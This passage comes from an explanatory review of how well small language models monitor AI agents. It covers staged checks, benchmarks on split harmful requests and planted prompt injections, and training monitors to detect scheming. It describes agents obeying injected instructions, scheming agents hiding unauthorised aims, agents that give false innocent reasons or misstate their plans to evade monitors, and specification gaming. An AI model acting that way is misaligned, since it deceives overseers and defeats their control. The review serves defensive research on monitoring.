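| GPT-4.1 | 45.9 / 6.8 / 1.4 | 6.5 / 5.9 / 14.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 / 15.5 | 15.3 / 26.9 / 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.8 / 17.8 / 1.4 | 10.0 / 4.7 / 18.2 | 47.7 / 37.4 / 29.0 | 26.7 / 27.5 / 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 / 0.8 / 1.1 | 4.1 / 10.0 / 17.6 | 3.5 / 1.6 / 0.3 | 41.4 / 52.0 / 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.4 / 8.5 / 1.4 | 5.9 / 8.8 / 17.6 | 49.0 / 14.5 / 16.8 | 19.8 / 29.4 / 12.5 |
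| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 / 6.8 / 1.8 | 8.8 / 18.2 / 9.4 | 32.9 / 9.7 / 15.2 | 24.2 / 37.5 / 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9 / 56.4 / 4.6 | 32.4 / 14.1 / 19.4 | 66.8 / 59.7 / 51.0 | 16.9 / 13.9 / 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.5 / 2.2 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 6.7 / 11.2 | 13.1 / 10.3 / 19.5 | 39.8 / 43.1 / 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6 / 5.1 / 2.0 | 26.5 / 34.8 / 17.6 | 26.5 / 14.2 / 15.2 | 38.3 / 41.8 / 18.1 |
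| Qwen-3.5-9B | 57.8 / 33.9 / 4.2 | 18.8 / 22.9 / 16.5 | 35.5 / 35.2 / 33.3 | 38.3 / 39.2 / 14.7 |

She and colleagues conclude that small models with staged checks may offer a practical trade-off between cost and performance. Their data on underspecified requests support this. As one-shot judges, the models missed between 17.8% and 70.9% of the misaligned cases. With the staged check, every model missed less than 5%, so even the weakest small model missed far fewer cases than the best one-shot judge.

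The stages helped the weakest models most. With the criteria in a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still missed 56.4% and Qwen 33.9%. The other nine models missed 8.0% on average, and the stages reduced that to 1.6%. Weak models apparently apply several criteria more reliably one at a time than in a single pass.

The method would probably do worse on other test sets, though. She and colleagues chose these cases because they lack necessary information, which is what the last check looks for, and they labelled the trajectories by their own definition of misalignment.

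The WorkBench results are more mixed. GPT-5 mini is the best evidence for using a small model. With the staged check, it missed 2.9% of misaligned trajectories and flagged 14.2% of successful ones, while GPT-5 as a one-shot judge missed 2.3% and flagged 45.2%. In an average run, each missed one or two of the 62 misaligned trajectories, but GPT-5 mini interrupted about 46 of the 326 successful ones and GPT-5 about 147. GPT-5 mini also cost less, even with the extra calls.

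Other small models did much worse. With the staged check, GPT-4.1 mini still missed 29.0%, Qwen 33.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 51.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were in between, missing 15.2% and 16.8%. For Qwen, the stages barely changed detection on WorkBench but cut interventions by more than half.

A model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size. GPT-5 mini missed a tenth as many misaligned trajectories as GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed a third as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 mini also missed fewer than the larger GPT-4.1, which missed 15.5%. The experiment predates GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which might do better. The labelled trajectories, prompts and code are public, so anyone can run the test on newer models.

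On WorkBench, two large models had higher miss rates with the staged check than as one-shot judges. GPT-5's rose from 2.3% to 7.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 13.1% to 19.5%. These increases are only three or four trajectories, so they could easily be chance. Inferred plans might also be part of the cause. Neither test set recorded the agent's plans, so GPT-5 inferred them from the context and the proposed action. If the action was a mistake, the inferred plan may describe the mistake as the goal, and the action would then fit the plan.

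The reconstructed plans could also have helped the small monitors, because a larger model had already inferred the purpose of each action. In real use the agent would supply the plans, and a weaker agent might supply less useful ones.

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the design that missed more also intervened far less often. It is hard to tell whether that design is a better monitor or is just less likely to flag anything. Each monitor answered only "Aligned" or "Misaligned", so there was no threshold to adjust to compare the designs at the same intervention rate.

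GPT-4.1 allows such a comparison because it flagged about 15% of successful trajectories both as a one-shot judge and with the staged check. Its miss rate fell from 64.8% to 15.5%, so for that model the staged check was better at separating misaligned cases from harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures on WorkBench, with one miss in 310 verdicts (0.3%).

The study tested whether the improvements could be due to chance. For each trajectory, it averaged each monitor's five verdicts and took the difference between the two monitors. It then compared the average difference across trajectories with the averages from 10,000 rounds of randomly flipping the differences' signs. On underspecified requests, the staged check significantly outperformed the one-shot judge with all eleven models. On WorkBench, it lowered the miss rate for nine models, significantly for six of them. Four of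 those six are small models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and the two Flash-Lite models.

GPT-5 mini did well on both sets, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed half of the WorkBench errors with the same prompts, so a staged check doesn't make every cheap model good enough. Before relying on a small model, an operator would have to test it on the kinds of mistakes its own agents make.

### What the extra calls cost

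The staged check cost almost four times as much per case as the one-shot judge, on average, for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at July 2026 prices. Most of the cost was for output. Choosing a cheaper model can more than offset the added cost of the staged check. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost less with the staged check than GPT-5 did as a one-shot judge.

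Interrupting the user can cost more than running either monitor. If each interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, then at the WorkBench rates one-shot GPT-5 would cost about 23 cents in interruptions per successful task, and staged GPT-5 mini about 7 cents. The difference is more than ten times the average price of a staged check. It would matter less in a cascade, where another monitor could clear many of the false alarms before they reached the user.

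The staged checks would probably take somewhat more calls per case in ordinary use, where misaligned actions should be rarer. The average of 3.6 calls comes from two sets in which 37% of the trajectories were misaligned, and the process can stop early when an action is misaligned. Stopping early may have saved few calls in this experiment, however, because the underspecified cases should mostly fail at the last check.

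The calls also have to run one after another, so the delay grows with the number of stages. Qwen's 7.5 seconds per case came from a server set to handle one request at a time. She and colleagues treat the 2.9 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as approximate, since it varies with the network and how busy the provider is. Even 2.9 seconds per case would add up for an agent that makes hundreds of changes in a session.

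### Longer runs and dishonest agents

The trajectories averaged only 2.1 steps on WorkBench and 2.2 on the underspecified requests. In about nine out of ten misaligned trajectories, the first misaligned action came by the second step, so the monitor had little to read and the relevant evidence was nearby. In a trajectory of hundreds of steps, a value might come from a file the agent read an hour earlier, and the user might have changed the instructions since. The experiment did not test how well a small model would find the right evidence in a trajectory that long.

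On long runs, the staged check should use roughly twice as many input tokens as a one-shot judge that rereads the history at every action. The description of the stages suggests that two of its calls need that history, one to search for evidence about the parameters and one to search for other reasonable actions. The other calls need little more than the plan and the tool's documentation. Prompt caching could reduce the difference if the two calls that need the history begin with the same text.

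The experiment also excluded agents that act with malicious intent. She and colleagues set out to catch honest misunderstandings, and a dishonest agent could exploit their method. The monitor takes the plan from the agent, so an agent that wanted to move money for its own purposes could describe the transfer as part of the task. The amount and recipient would still need a source, but any earlier tool result qualifies. If an attacker plants an account number in a web page and the agent reads it, the number counts as traceable.

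The monitor also doesn't check text or code that the agent composes. In the rent example, that is only a short note. But a coding agent may compose an entire script, and a trick like the split token in OpenAI's incident could go unchecked inside it.

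## Benchmarks that compare many monitor models

She and her colleagues tested their eleven models on trajectories about two steps long, in which the agent had made an honest mistake. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover more models and behaviour that is less innocent. On these benchmarks, larger models often detect more, but changing the question the monitor is asked sometimes makes a bigger difference than changing the model.

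### Twenty-two models on paired answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 12 proprietary and 10 open-source models on 3,010 responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems. The responses come in pairs, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. The monitor reads the task and a single response, then answers whether it detects misbehaviour. There are three kinds:

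- **Safety and permission violations.** The response helps with a harmful request or contains insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias.** The response gives a wrong answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a colleague prefers option D. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming.** The response exploits a loophole, for example by adding notes meant to sway an automatic reviewer.

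The table gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate, in that order, for four models that answered yes or no without an explanation. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B are the small models, and DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |
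| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |

Either rate is easy to misread on its own. A monitor that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. One that flags a random fifth of all responses has a false alarm rate of 20%, which looks respectable, but a miss rate of 80%. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they discuss, ranks poorly on misses but has relatively few false alarms. We would expect this result from a model that rarely flags anything, whether or not it can recognise misbehaviour.

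A rough correction is to subtract the false alarm rate from the share of misbehaviour caught. Random flagging then scores zero and a perfect monitor scores 100 points. Overall, GPT-4o-mini scores 32 points, Qwen3-14B 31, DeepSeek-V3 42 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49. By this measure, the two small models are about equally good at telling the responses apart, and both are clearly worse than the other two.

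The same subtraction changes which misbehaviour looks hardest to detect. Three of the four models have their highest miss rate on sycophancy, but they also raise the fewest false alarms there, and the difference is 37 to 58 points. For specification gaming it is only 15 to 32, possibly because both responses in a pair answer the same request, which contains the loophole. A monitor that reacts to the suspicious request will flag the honest response too. In the sycophancy pairs, the honest answer seems to come from a prompt without the hint, so a false alarm is less likely.

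Across all 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Much of the difference between monitors, though not all, therefore comes from how readily they flag. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures. Llama 3.1 was among the worst for false alarms at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the larger size did not solve the problem in that family.

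Qwen3-8B also did about as well as Qwen3-14B. Depending on the type of task, it missed 15% to 17% of safety violations, 53% to 60% of sycophancy and 37% to 43% of specification gaming. Its false alarm rates were similar or lower.

Some of the labels may be wrong. For harmful requests, the pairs come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, and the better answer may still be bad. Some of the "false alarms" on safety violations could therefore be correct detections.

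#### Asking for evidence

Yang and colleagues also told the monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. All four models in the table then missed less misbehaviour, but the false-alarm rates of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 12 to 22 percentage points, and their scores on the subtraction fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that changes to the prompt mostly move a monitor along the trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms.

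Qwen3-14B is an exception. Its miss rate fell from 30% to 20% and its false alarm rate from 39% to 36%. This raised its score from 31 points to 44, ahead of the other three models under the same instructions. When the prompt instead included a few labelled examples, its miss rate stayed at 30% and its false alarm rate fell to 29%. With the plain question it is the weakest of the four, so a ranking from one prompt isn't enough to choose between them.

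The benchmark provides little evidence about the most expensive models. Yang and colleagues concentrated on models priced below $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of what OpenAI now charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, because monitoring costs add up. The benchmark also doesn't test agents using tools, since most of the samples are single answers.

### Size and recall on agent trajectories

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark from about 6,200 agent trajectories. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, the agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool result, such as a request in an email to send money. The harmful split-request trajectories average 30 messages in the main set and 42 in a harder set, where the user mixes in harmless requests. Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote the agent's messages and made up the tool results, except in the openings of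 the planted-instruction trajectories, which come from recorded runs.

Most of the comparison across models uses three prompts. The single-message prompt contains only the agent's latest message. The conversation prompt contains everything so far, and the monitor assesses how malicious the tasks are as a whole. The action prompt contains the same history, but the monitor assesses only the agent's latest action. The table gives recall with the false alarm rate held to 10%.

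| Monitor | Split requests, conversation prompt | Split requests, action prompt | Planted instructions, action prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 88.3% | 77.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.3% | 89.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.5% | 92.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.9% | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 93.6% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.9% | 97.7% |

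The four Qwen3.5 models provide the clearest test of size in the table because they belong to one family and ran with the same settings. With the conversation prompt, performance on split requests improves little beyond four billion parameters. Larger models do much better on planted instructions. Of the 1,881 harmful injection trajectories, the 2B model missed about a thousand and the 27B model missed about four.

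Size is a poor guide to which monitor performs better when the models come from different families. Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer planted instructions than Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model with about an eighth of the parameters. Results from She et al. support the same conclusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5's poor result on split requests comes mostly from its coarse scoring. Its AUC there was about 0.946, almost the same as the 9B model's with the action prompt. But Haiku gave each message a single whole-number score, while the Qwen scores are averages of five. Flagging at 9 or above would have raised false alarms on about 14% of harmless trajectories, so the false-alarm limit forced the threshold up to 10, where there were no false alarms and recall was 54.9%. An operator who could accept the 14% rate would get much higher recall. Haiku's figures are also less certain because it ran on only a quarter of the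 trajectories.

None of these attacks involves an agent that is trying to hide, so high recall on the benchmark is not evidence that a monitor of any size would stop a deliberate saboteur. Pramod and colleagues had Gemma reword trajectories that a monitor had caught, changing the agent's commentary and the planted text but leaving its actions alone. With the action prompt, at most 2 of 40 rewritten trajectories escaped detection. But they also cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks built for an agent that wants to evade its monitor. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model, missed 20 of them in all ten attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

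### What the monitor has to judge

The table leaves out results for the conversation prompt on planted instructions because most models had no usable threshold with it. With Gemma monitoring the same trajectories, AUC was 0.521 for the conversation prompt and 0.985 for the action prompt. The two setups differed only in the monitor's instructions and the points at which it gave a score.

Every injection trajectory contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent reads it and carries on with the user's task. A monitor that rates the whole conversation therefore finds something malicious in both harmful and harmless trajectories. Only the agent's response distinguishes them, and the action prompt directs the monitor to that response.

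All nine models that ran both prompts did better with the action prompt. Their AUC was between 0.504 and 0.711 with the conversation prompt and between 0.814 and 0.992 with the action prompt. Even the smallest model, with two billion parameters, did better with the action prompt than any model, including Llama 3.1 70B, did with the conversation prompt. The action prompt also uses less compute, because the monitor gives a score only when the agent acts, not at every message.

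With the action prompt, Gemma's AUC on split requests fell by only 0.008, but the 2B model's recall dropped by about ten points. The harm in a split request lies in how the pieces fit together, and a weak model may need a direct question about the whole request to detect it. An operator with a very small monitor might have to run both prompts, which would reduce the saving.

The 2B model also performed poorly on long inputs. It caught 59.1% of planted instructions when it was given only the agent's latest message, but 46.3% when it was given the full history. Every other model did better with the full history. The 27B model, for example, went from 75.1% to 99.8%.

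Larger models can have the same problem in other settings. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike and colleagues, 2026) reports that current monitors often do better when they see less of the agent's reasoning and actions. One remedy from that paper uses a first call to pick out suspicious quotes and a second to score only those quotes. Pramod and colleagues' adaptation of this method did about as well as the action prompt with Gemma but worse on split requests with Qwen3.6 27B, and it requires an extra call each time.

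#### When the agent refuses

An agent may also notice partway through a series of requests that they are leading toward harm, and refuse to continue. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 trajectories of this kind by copying harmful ones up to a chosen point and ending the copies with a refusal. They count a flag as a false alarm if the agent refuses before doing anything harmful.

With the conversation prompt, every monitor except Haiku, whose threshold was stuck at 10, flagged between 82% and 99% of the trajectories that ended before any harm. Most gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10, apparently because naming the suspected fraud confirmed that the conversation was about fraud. With the action prompt, monitors flagged 28% to 58%, still far above the 10% limit. A larger model didn't help, as Qwen3.5 2B flagged 36% and the 27B version flagged 40%.

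Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the operator wants. The user did ask for the harmful steps, so the flags would be useful to a company looking for abusive customers. A company that only wants to stop its agents from causing harm would be paying people to read trajectories in which nothing harmful happened.

### When the flag arrives

Recall and AUC don't measure when a monitor raises a flag, so Pramod and colleagues add a timing score based on what they call the harm window. The window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

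In the phishing trajectory described earlier, the window runs from message 25, where the agent sets out to send the phishing email to staff, to message 68, where it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag at message 14, where the agent has only drafted the email, counts as too early. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of ten messages for split requests and two for planted instructions.

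The table shows how Gemma's results on split requests change. The third column uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data within the 10% limit. For the last column, Pramod and colleagues set the threshold using a tenth of the harmless trajectories before scoring the rest, and averaged the results over 500 random choices of that tenth.

| Gemma's instructions | AUC | Flagged in time, best threshold | Flagged in time, threshold set beforehand |
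|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation prompt | 0.960 | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Extract quotes, then score them | 0.953 | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| Action prompt | 0.952 | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Single-message prompt | 0.904 | 33.4% | 32.7% |

The top three monitors have almost the same AUC, but their timing scores differ by a factor of three. Nearly all the lost credit comes from flagging too early.

The differences are partly due to how the window is defined. The conversation prompt often makes the monitor flag the user's request, one message before the agent acts on it. A flag that early would still be useful in practice, but it falls outside the window, which can only open on a message from the agent. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's messages, the conversation prompt's result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action prompt's.

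They also examined 21 of the early flags by hand, with help from a language model. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a plain mistake. The position of the label is a judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose where each window opened for split requests, and when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the task on 40 trajectories, it picked the same message in 27.

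The last column matters more for choosing a monitor by this score. When the threshold is set in advance, the single-message prompt overtakes the action prompt, though it has the lowest AUC of the four. The timing score is sensitive to the threshold because a stricter one can delay the first flag until the window opens, which raises the score, whereas a stricter threshold cannot raise recall.

Setting a threshold in advance can also lower recall if there is little data to calibrate on. In one split with 58 harmless trajectories for calibration, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 13% with Gemma and the action prompt. With Qwen3.6 27B and the quote-extraction method, it gave 1.3%, and recall was 54% instead of the 86% possible with the best threshold. Operators can avoid this problem because they normally have far more harmless traffic to calibrate on.

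Model size hardly affects how often a monitor flags split requests in time. With the action prompt and the best threshold, Qwen3.5 2B flagged 46.9% in time and the 27B version flagged 52.0%. On planted instructions, the 2B model flagged 25.6% in time and the 27B model 94.2%, mostly because the smaller model never flags many of the attacks.

### Letting the monitor reason for longer

Asking a monitor to reason step by step barely changed its AUC on split requests, although the monitor produced far more output. The case for long reasoning looks even weaker in the results on planted instructions.

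Pramod and colleagues started with a short prompt that asks for the probability that a stream of user messages and tool results is malicious. With Gemma as the monitor, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised AUC from 0.511 to 0.585. Showing the monitor the agent's messages and asking about the agent's latest action, without step-by-step reasoning, raised AUC to 0.852. With Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning left AUC at about 0.62, and the second change raised it to 0.987.

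The prompt that led to the longest outputs in the study had the monitor list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and give each a probability. With this prompt, Qwen3.6 27B produced about 52,600 output tokens per trajectory, which would cost 2.6 cents even at GPT-6 Luna's price. The AUC on split requests was 0.965, compared with 0.966 for the short prompt.

Reasoning had mixed effects on timing. With the short prompt, it raised the share of split-request attacks that Gemma flagged in time from 13.6% to 26.1%, but slightly lowered Qwen3.6's share. With a prompt that listed categories of harm, it lowered Qwen3.6's share from 22.3% to 7.3%.

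Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps a small model. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers directly, had a markedly higher miss rate than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons first. Two much larger models, DeepSeek's reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.1, had miss rates similar to each other. These results would fit the idea that reasoning makes up for a lack of size, but they include only one pair of small models, and a lower miss rate can mean that a model flags more.

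These comparisons are mostly between long reasoning and short answers. The three main prompts in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark already require two or three sentences of explanation before the score, so the results don't support removing reasoning entirely. They suggest that an operator should try asking the monitor a different question before paying for a longer answer.

### Which models gain from elaborate questioning

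She and colleagues found that weak models gained the most from a staged check. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports nearly the opposite. It compares five monitoring strategies on five models and two types of agent task. The strategies include interrogation, in which the monitor questions the agent about what it did, and debate, in which models argue for and against the agent and a judge decides. In blind debate, the judge reads only the arguments, not the trajectory.

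Blind debate had the best average result across the models and raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. GPT-4o-mini improved less under every strategy. The paper concludes that elaborate strategies help stronger monitors more and do little for weak ones. But a direct question was enough for GPT-5, presumably the strongest of the models named. The gain was therefore largest for a model of intermediate ability, which could follow the arguments but still needed them.

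The WorkBench results in She et al. look much like this. The staged check reduced misses there far more for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini, and barely reduced them for Qwen-3.5-9B. GPT-5 had almost no misses to reduce. The two studies conflict only on the underspecified requests, where every weak model ended up missing less than 5%.

The most likely explanation is that researchers did the hard thinking for the staged check beforehand, working out what could go wrong and turning it into narrow questions. For an underspecified request, the last question is almost exactly what the monitor needs to find out, so a weak model only has to answer it. In a debate, the judge has to decide without such help which of two persuasive arguments is true, and a weak judge may be no better at that than at reading the trajectory.

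The studies also use different measures. AUC improves only when a monitor separates the two classes better, while a miss rate can also fall because the monitor flags more. This can't explain the whole disagreement, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in She and colleagues' experiment, reduced both its misses and its false alarms on the underspecified requests. The difference in the agent behavior being monitored may matter more. Agents in the debate study could be exploiting loopholes, and on such tasks the agent's own reasoning sometimes misled judges who read it, whereas She and colleagues' agents had nothing to conceal.

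This suggests that structure helps a small model when it supplies knowledge the model lacks. An operator who already knows which mistakes to expect can provide that knowledge in a written list of specific questions. No such list exists for unexpected misbehaviour, so a stronger model is probably the better choice there.

### Skill with structured text

Agents write tool calls in JSON, which a monitor has to read. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, models that screen for unsafe content or behaviour, on trajectories with several tool calls. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary, general-purpose models did better than specialised guardrails, and accuracy did not rise steadily with model size.

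*Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a blog post about the study, reports that guardrail performance had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on structured-data tasks and almost none with the usual tests of resistance to jailbreaks. If that holds up, how well small models handle structured data is a better basis for choosing between them than how well they refuse harmful requests. The correlation doesn't show that reading JSON is the bottleneck, however, because newer models tend to be better at structured data and at most other things.

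Pramod and colleagues doubt that explanation. They tested two specialised guardrails, Llama Guard 4 12B and Qwen3Guard 8B, and found that giving each message its own turn instead of merging neighbouring ones changed AUC by at most 0.019. They infer that the guardrails perform poorly because they check for a list of forbidden topics, which doesn't include an agent obeying an instruction its user never gave.

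Their test is not strong, because it changed how the messages were grouped and didn't measure whether the model understands a tool call once it has found it. Llama Guard's AUC on planted instructions stayed at 0.80 when they replaced its built-in categories with a policy list for the benchmark. Either the new list didn't cover this failure or the model couldn't apply it.

Pramod and colleagues' results agree with Chen and colleagues' on which model to choose. Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of the planted-instruction attacks at the 10% limit, or 52% with the new policy list. Qwen3.5 4B, a general-purpose model with a third as many parameters, caught 73% with the action prompt.

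## Small models trained to be monitors

Llama Guard's weak results leave open whether training a monitor is worthwhile, because its developers trained it to recognise forbidden topics. A developer could instead fine-tune a small model to catch misbehaving agents, which means adjusting the finished model's parameters until it gives better verdicts on labelled examples of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning doesn't raise the model's cost per token, so the operator would save money on every trajectory if the small model could learn to detect misbehaviour as well as a large one. But nobody has labelled examples of everything an agent might do wrong, so the improvement has to carry over to misbehaviour that wasn't in the training examples.

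### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

In 2026, a research team trained open models to detect scheming, in which an agent pursues an unauthorised aim and hides it. These models, which the team called deliberative monitors, read only the agent's visible actions, because a scheming agent's written reasoning might be misleading.

The training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the small model learns to imitate worked answers:

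1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as teacher, reads a trajectory and a long description of scheming. It lists its observations, gives the best innocent explanation, works out what unauthorised aim the actions could serve, and settles on a score.
2. If the score contradicts the trajectory's label, the teacher tries again with guidance based on the label.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers for evidence, balance and consistency, and the team keeps the best one for each trajectory if it is good enough.
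4. The small model receives the trajectory with a short prompt, without the long description, and learns to reproduce the teacher's answer.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model now wrote its own reasoning and score, and training made high-reward answers more likely. Scores received more reward if they were readable, close to the label, and higher for misaligned trajectories than for harmless ones.

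The training data included up to 8,700 trajectories from five sources. The team tested the monitors on six other datasets, which covered sabotaged machine-learning research, tampered infrastructure code, and agents working with office tools or a computer screen. On average, the trained Qwen3.5-27B outperformed prompted versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and cost less to run, at about $2.78 per 1,000 trajectories. It also outperformed its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 detected more but cost much more.

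The $2.78 covers only running the monitor. An operator would also have to pay for the teacher's answers, the grading and the training. These added expenses make sense only if the monitor handles a lot of traffic.

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher. The team used the Brier score to measure what reinforcement learning added. This is the average squared difference between the monitor's score, read as a probability, and the true label. A perfect monitor gets 0, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

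| Model | Data like the training data, before → after reinforcement learning | Unfamiliar datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.044 → 0.034 | 0.200 → 0.196 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.040 → 0.033 | 0.135 → 0.134 |

The 8B model is almost as good as the 32B model on familiar data, but much closer to guessing on unfamiliar data. In each family the team trained, the larger model also did better at detection on the unfamiliar datasets. Training therefore didn't remove the advantage of size, which was clearest on the cases a developer can't prepare for.

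More varied training data helped somewhat. When the team added sources one at a time, those least like the starting data improved performance the most, but some additions in between made no difference or made performance worse.

### Whether a better prompt would do

Some of this improvement may be available without training. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated STRIDE and Gloom, two of the datasets that the deliberative monitors later trained on, but used them mainly to choose prompts. For STRIDE, one model wrote whole trajectories, including the tool results, and revised them until they looked realistic to another model. For Gloom, one model played an agent with a hidden aim while another played its environment.

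They tried 15 prompts on three large models and tested the winners on 7,500 trajectories in which agents ran real code. A program checked whether each attempted sabotage had worked. They scored detection with a partial AUC, which counts only false alarm rates up to 20% and is scaled so that guessing gives 0.1 and perfect detection gives 1. The monitor they chose on STRIDE reached 0.866, and the one they chose on Gloom reached 0.853. So invented trajectories are good enough for picking a prompt that works on more realistic ones.

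Storf and colleagues tried to improve the best prompts by hand and with automatic optimisers, but only the manual rewriting on STRIDE produced a significant gain. Several other attempts lowered test performance, apparently because the prompts became overfitted to quirks of the synthetic data.

Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6, an open model, reached the same limit. The best of the 15 prompts raised the model's partial AUC by 0.19 over a minimal prompt, and fine-tuning on the 2,000 invented trajectories did not improve significantly on that.

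This seems to contradict the results for the deliberative monitors, but the experiments differ in several ways. Kimi K2.6 is much larger than the Qwen models, and the deliberative-monitor team found that smaller models gained more from extra training data than larger ones in the same family. That team also had four times as many trajectories, including some from real command-line tasks. Storf and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the best of 15 prompts. If the deliberative monitors' untrained versions had only one short prompt, a better prompt might have narrowed their gap with the trained versions.

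Storf and colleagues describe their fine-tuning test as a pilot. It used one model and one training configuration, so more thorough training might give better results. An operator should probably still compare prompts before fine-tuning, since trying 15 prompts on 2,000 trajectories would cost about $83 at $2.78 per 1,000 verdicts.

It isn't clear what causes the limit. Storf and colleagues got only 0.81 even when they chose and refined a prompt on 1,000 trajectories from the test environments, so unrealistic training data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Their reading of the failures suggests another. Some agents disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless, and others gave a plausible technical reason for it. A monitor that sees only the trajectory may be unable to tell such a reason from a true one.

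The test was also easier than real use because Storf and colleagues dropped about 49% of the trajectories in which they had told the agent to carry out a sabotage. They dropped these because the agent had not completed the sabotage, but in some of them it may have tried and failed, and an operator would want to catch those attempts too.

### What carries over to other misbehaviour

The study by Yang and colleagues looks like the strongest evidence against training small monitors. They collected 153,581 labelled responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, either on all of them or on one kind of misbehaviour. They tested whether easily collected examples, such as insecure code and harmful answers, would teach a model to recognise specification gaming, examples of which are harder to collect.

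Training on insecure code reduced the miss rate on new insecure code from 59% to 0%, with only 3% false alarms. The same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on the full collection also raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code, from 49% to 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly improves detection of the kind of misbehaviour the model was trained on.

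The results of repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B are less discouraging if we look at false alarms as well as misses. Each table cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Trained on | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophantic answers | Gaming in code | Gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% / 40% | 17% / 40% | 60% / 5% | 43% / 47% | 37% / 13% |
| Insecure code | 0% / 3% | 34% / 26% | 71% / 9% | 90% / 1% | 56% / 0% |
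| Harmful answers | 36% / 25% | 15% / 14% | 73% / 0% | 44% / 19% | 35% / 2% |
| Sycophantic answers | 6% / 76% | 4% / 63% | 16% / 18% | 15% / 79% | 12% / 21% |

Before training on insecure code, the monitor was barely better than random at detecting gaming in code, flagging 57% of the gaming responses and 47% of the honest ones. After training, it flagged 10% and 1%. It missed about twice as many gaming responses as before, but its flags were much stronger evidence that a response was gaming. An operator who could lower its threshold might catch many of the responses it missed, but Yang and colleagues' monitors answered only yes or no, so we can't tell how many.

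Training on harmful answers did carry over to specification gaming, cutting false alarms from 47% to 19% in code and from 13% to 2% in written answers while barely changing the miss rates. Training on sycophancy had the opposite effect to training on insecure code. The monitor missed only 15% of gaming in code but flagged 79% of the honest code.

Fine-tuning on one kind of misbehaviour can change how readily a monitor flags everything else. Operators should therefore recalibrate the threshold after training, using harmless traffic of every kind the monitor will read.

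### Leaving one source out

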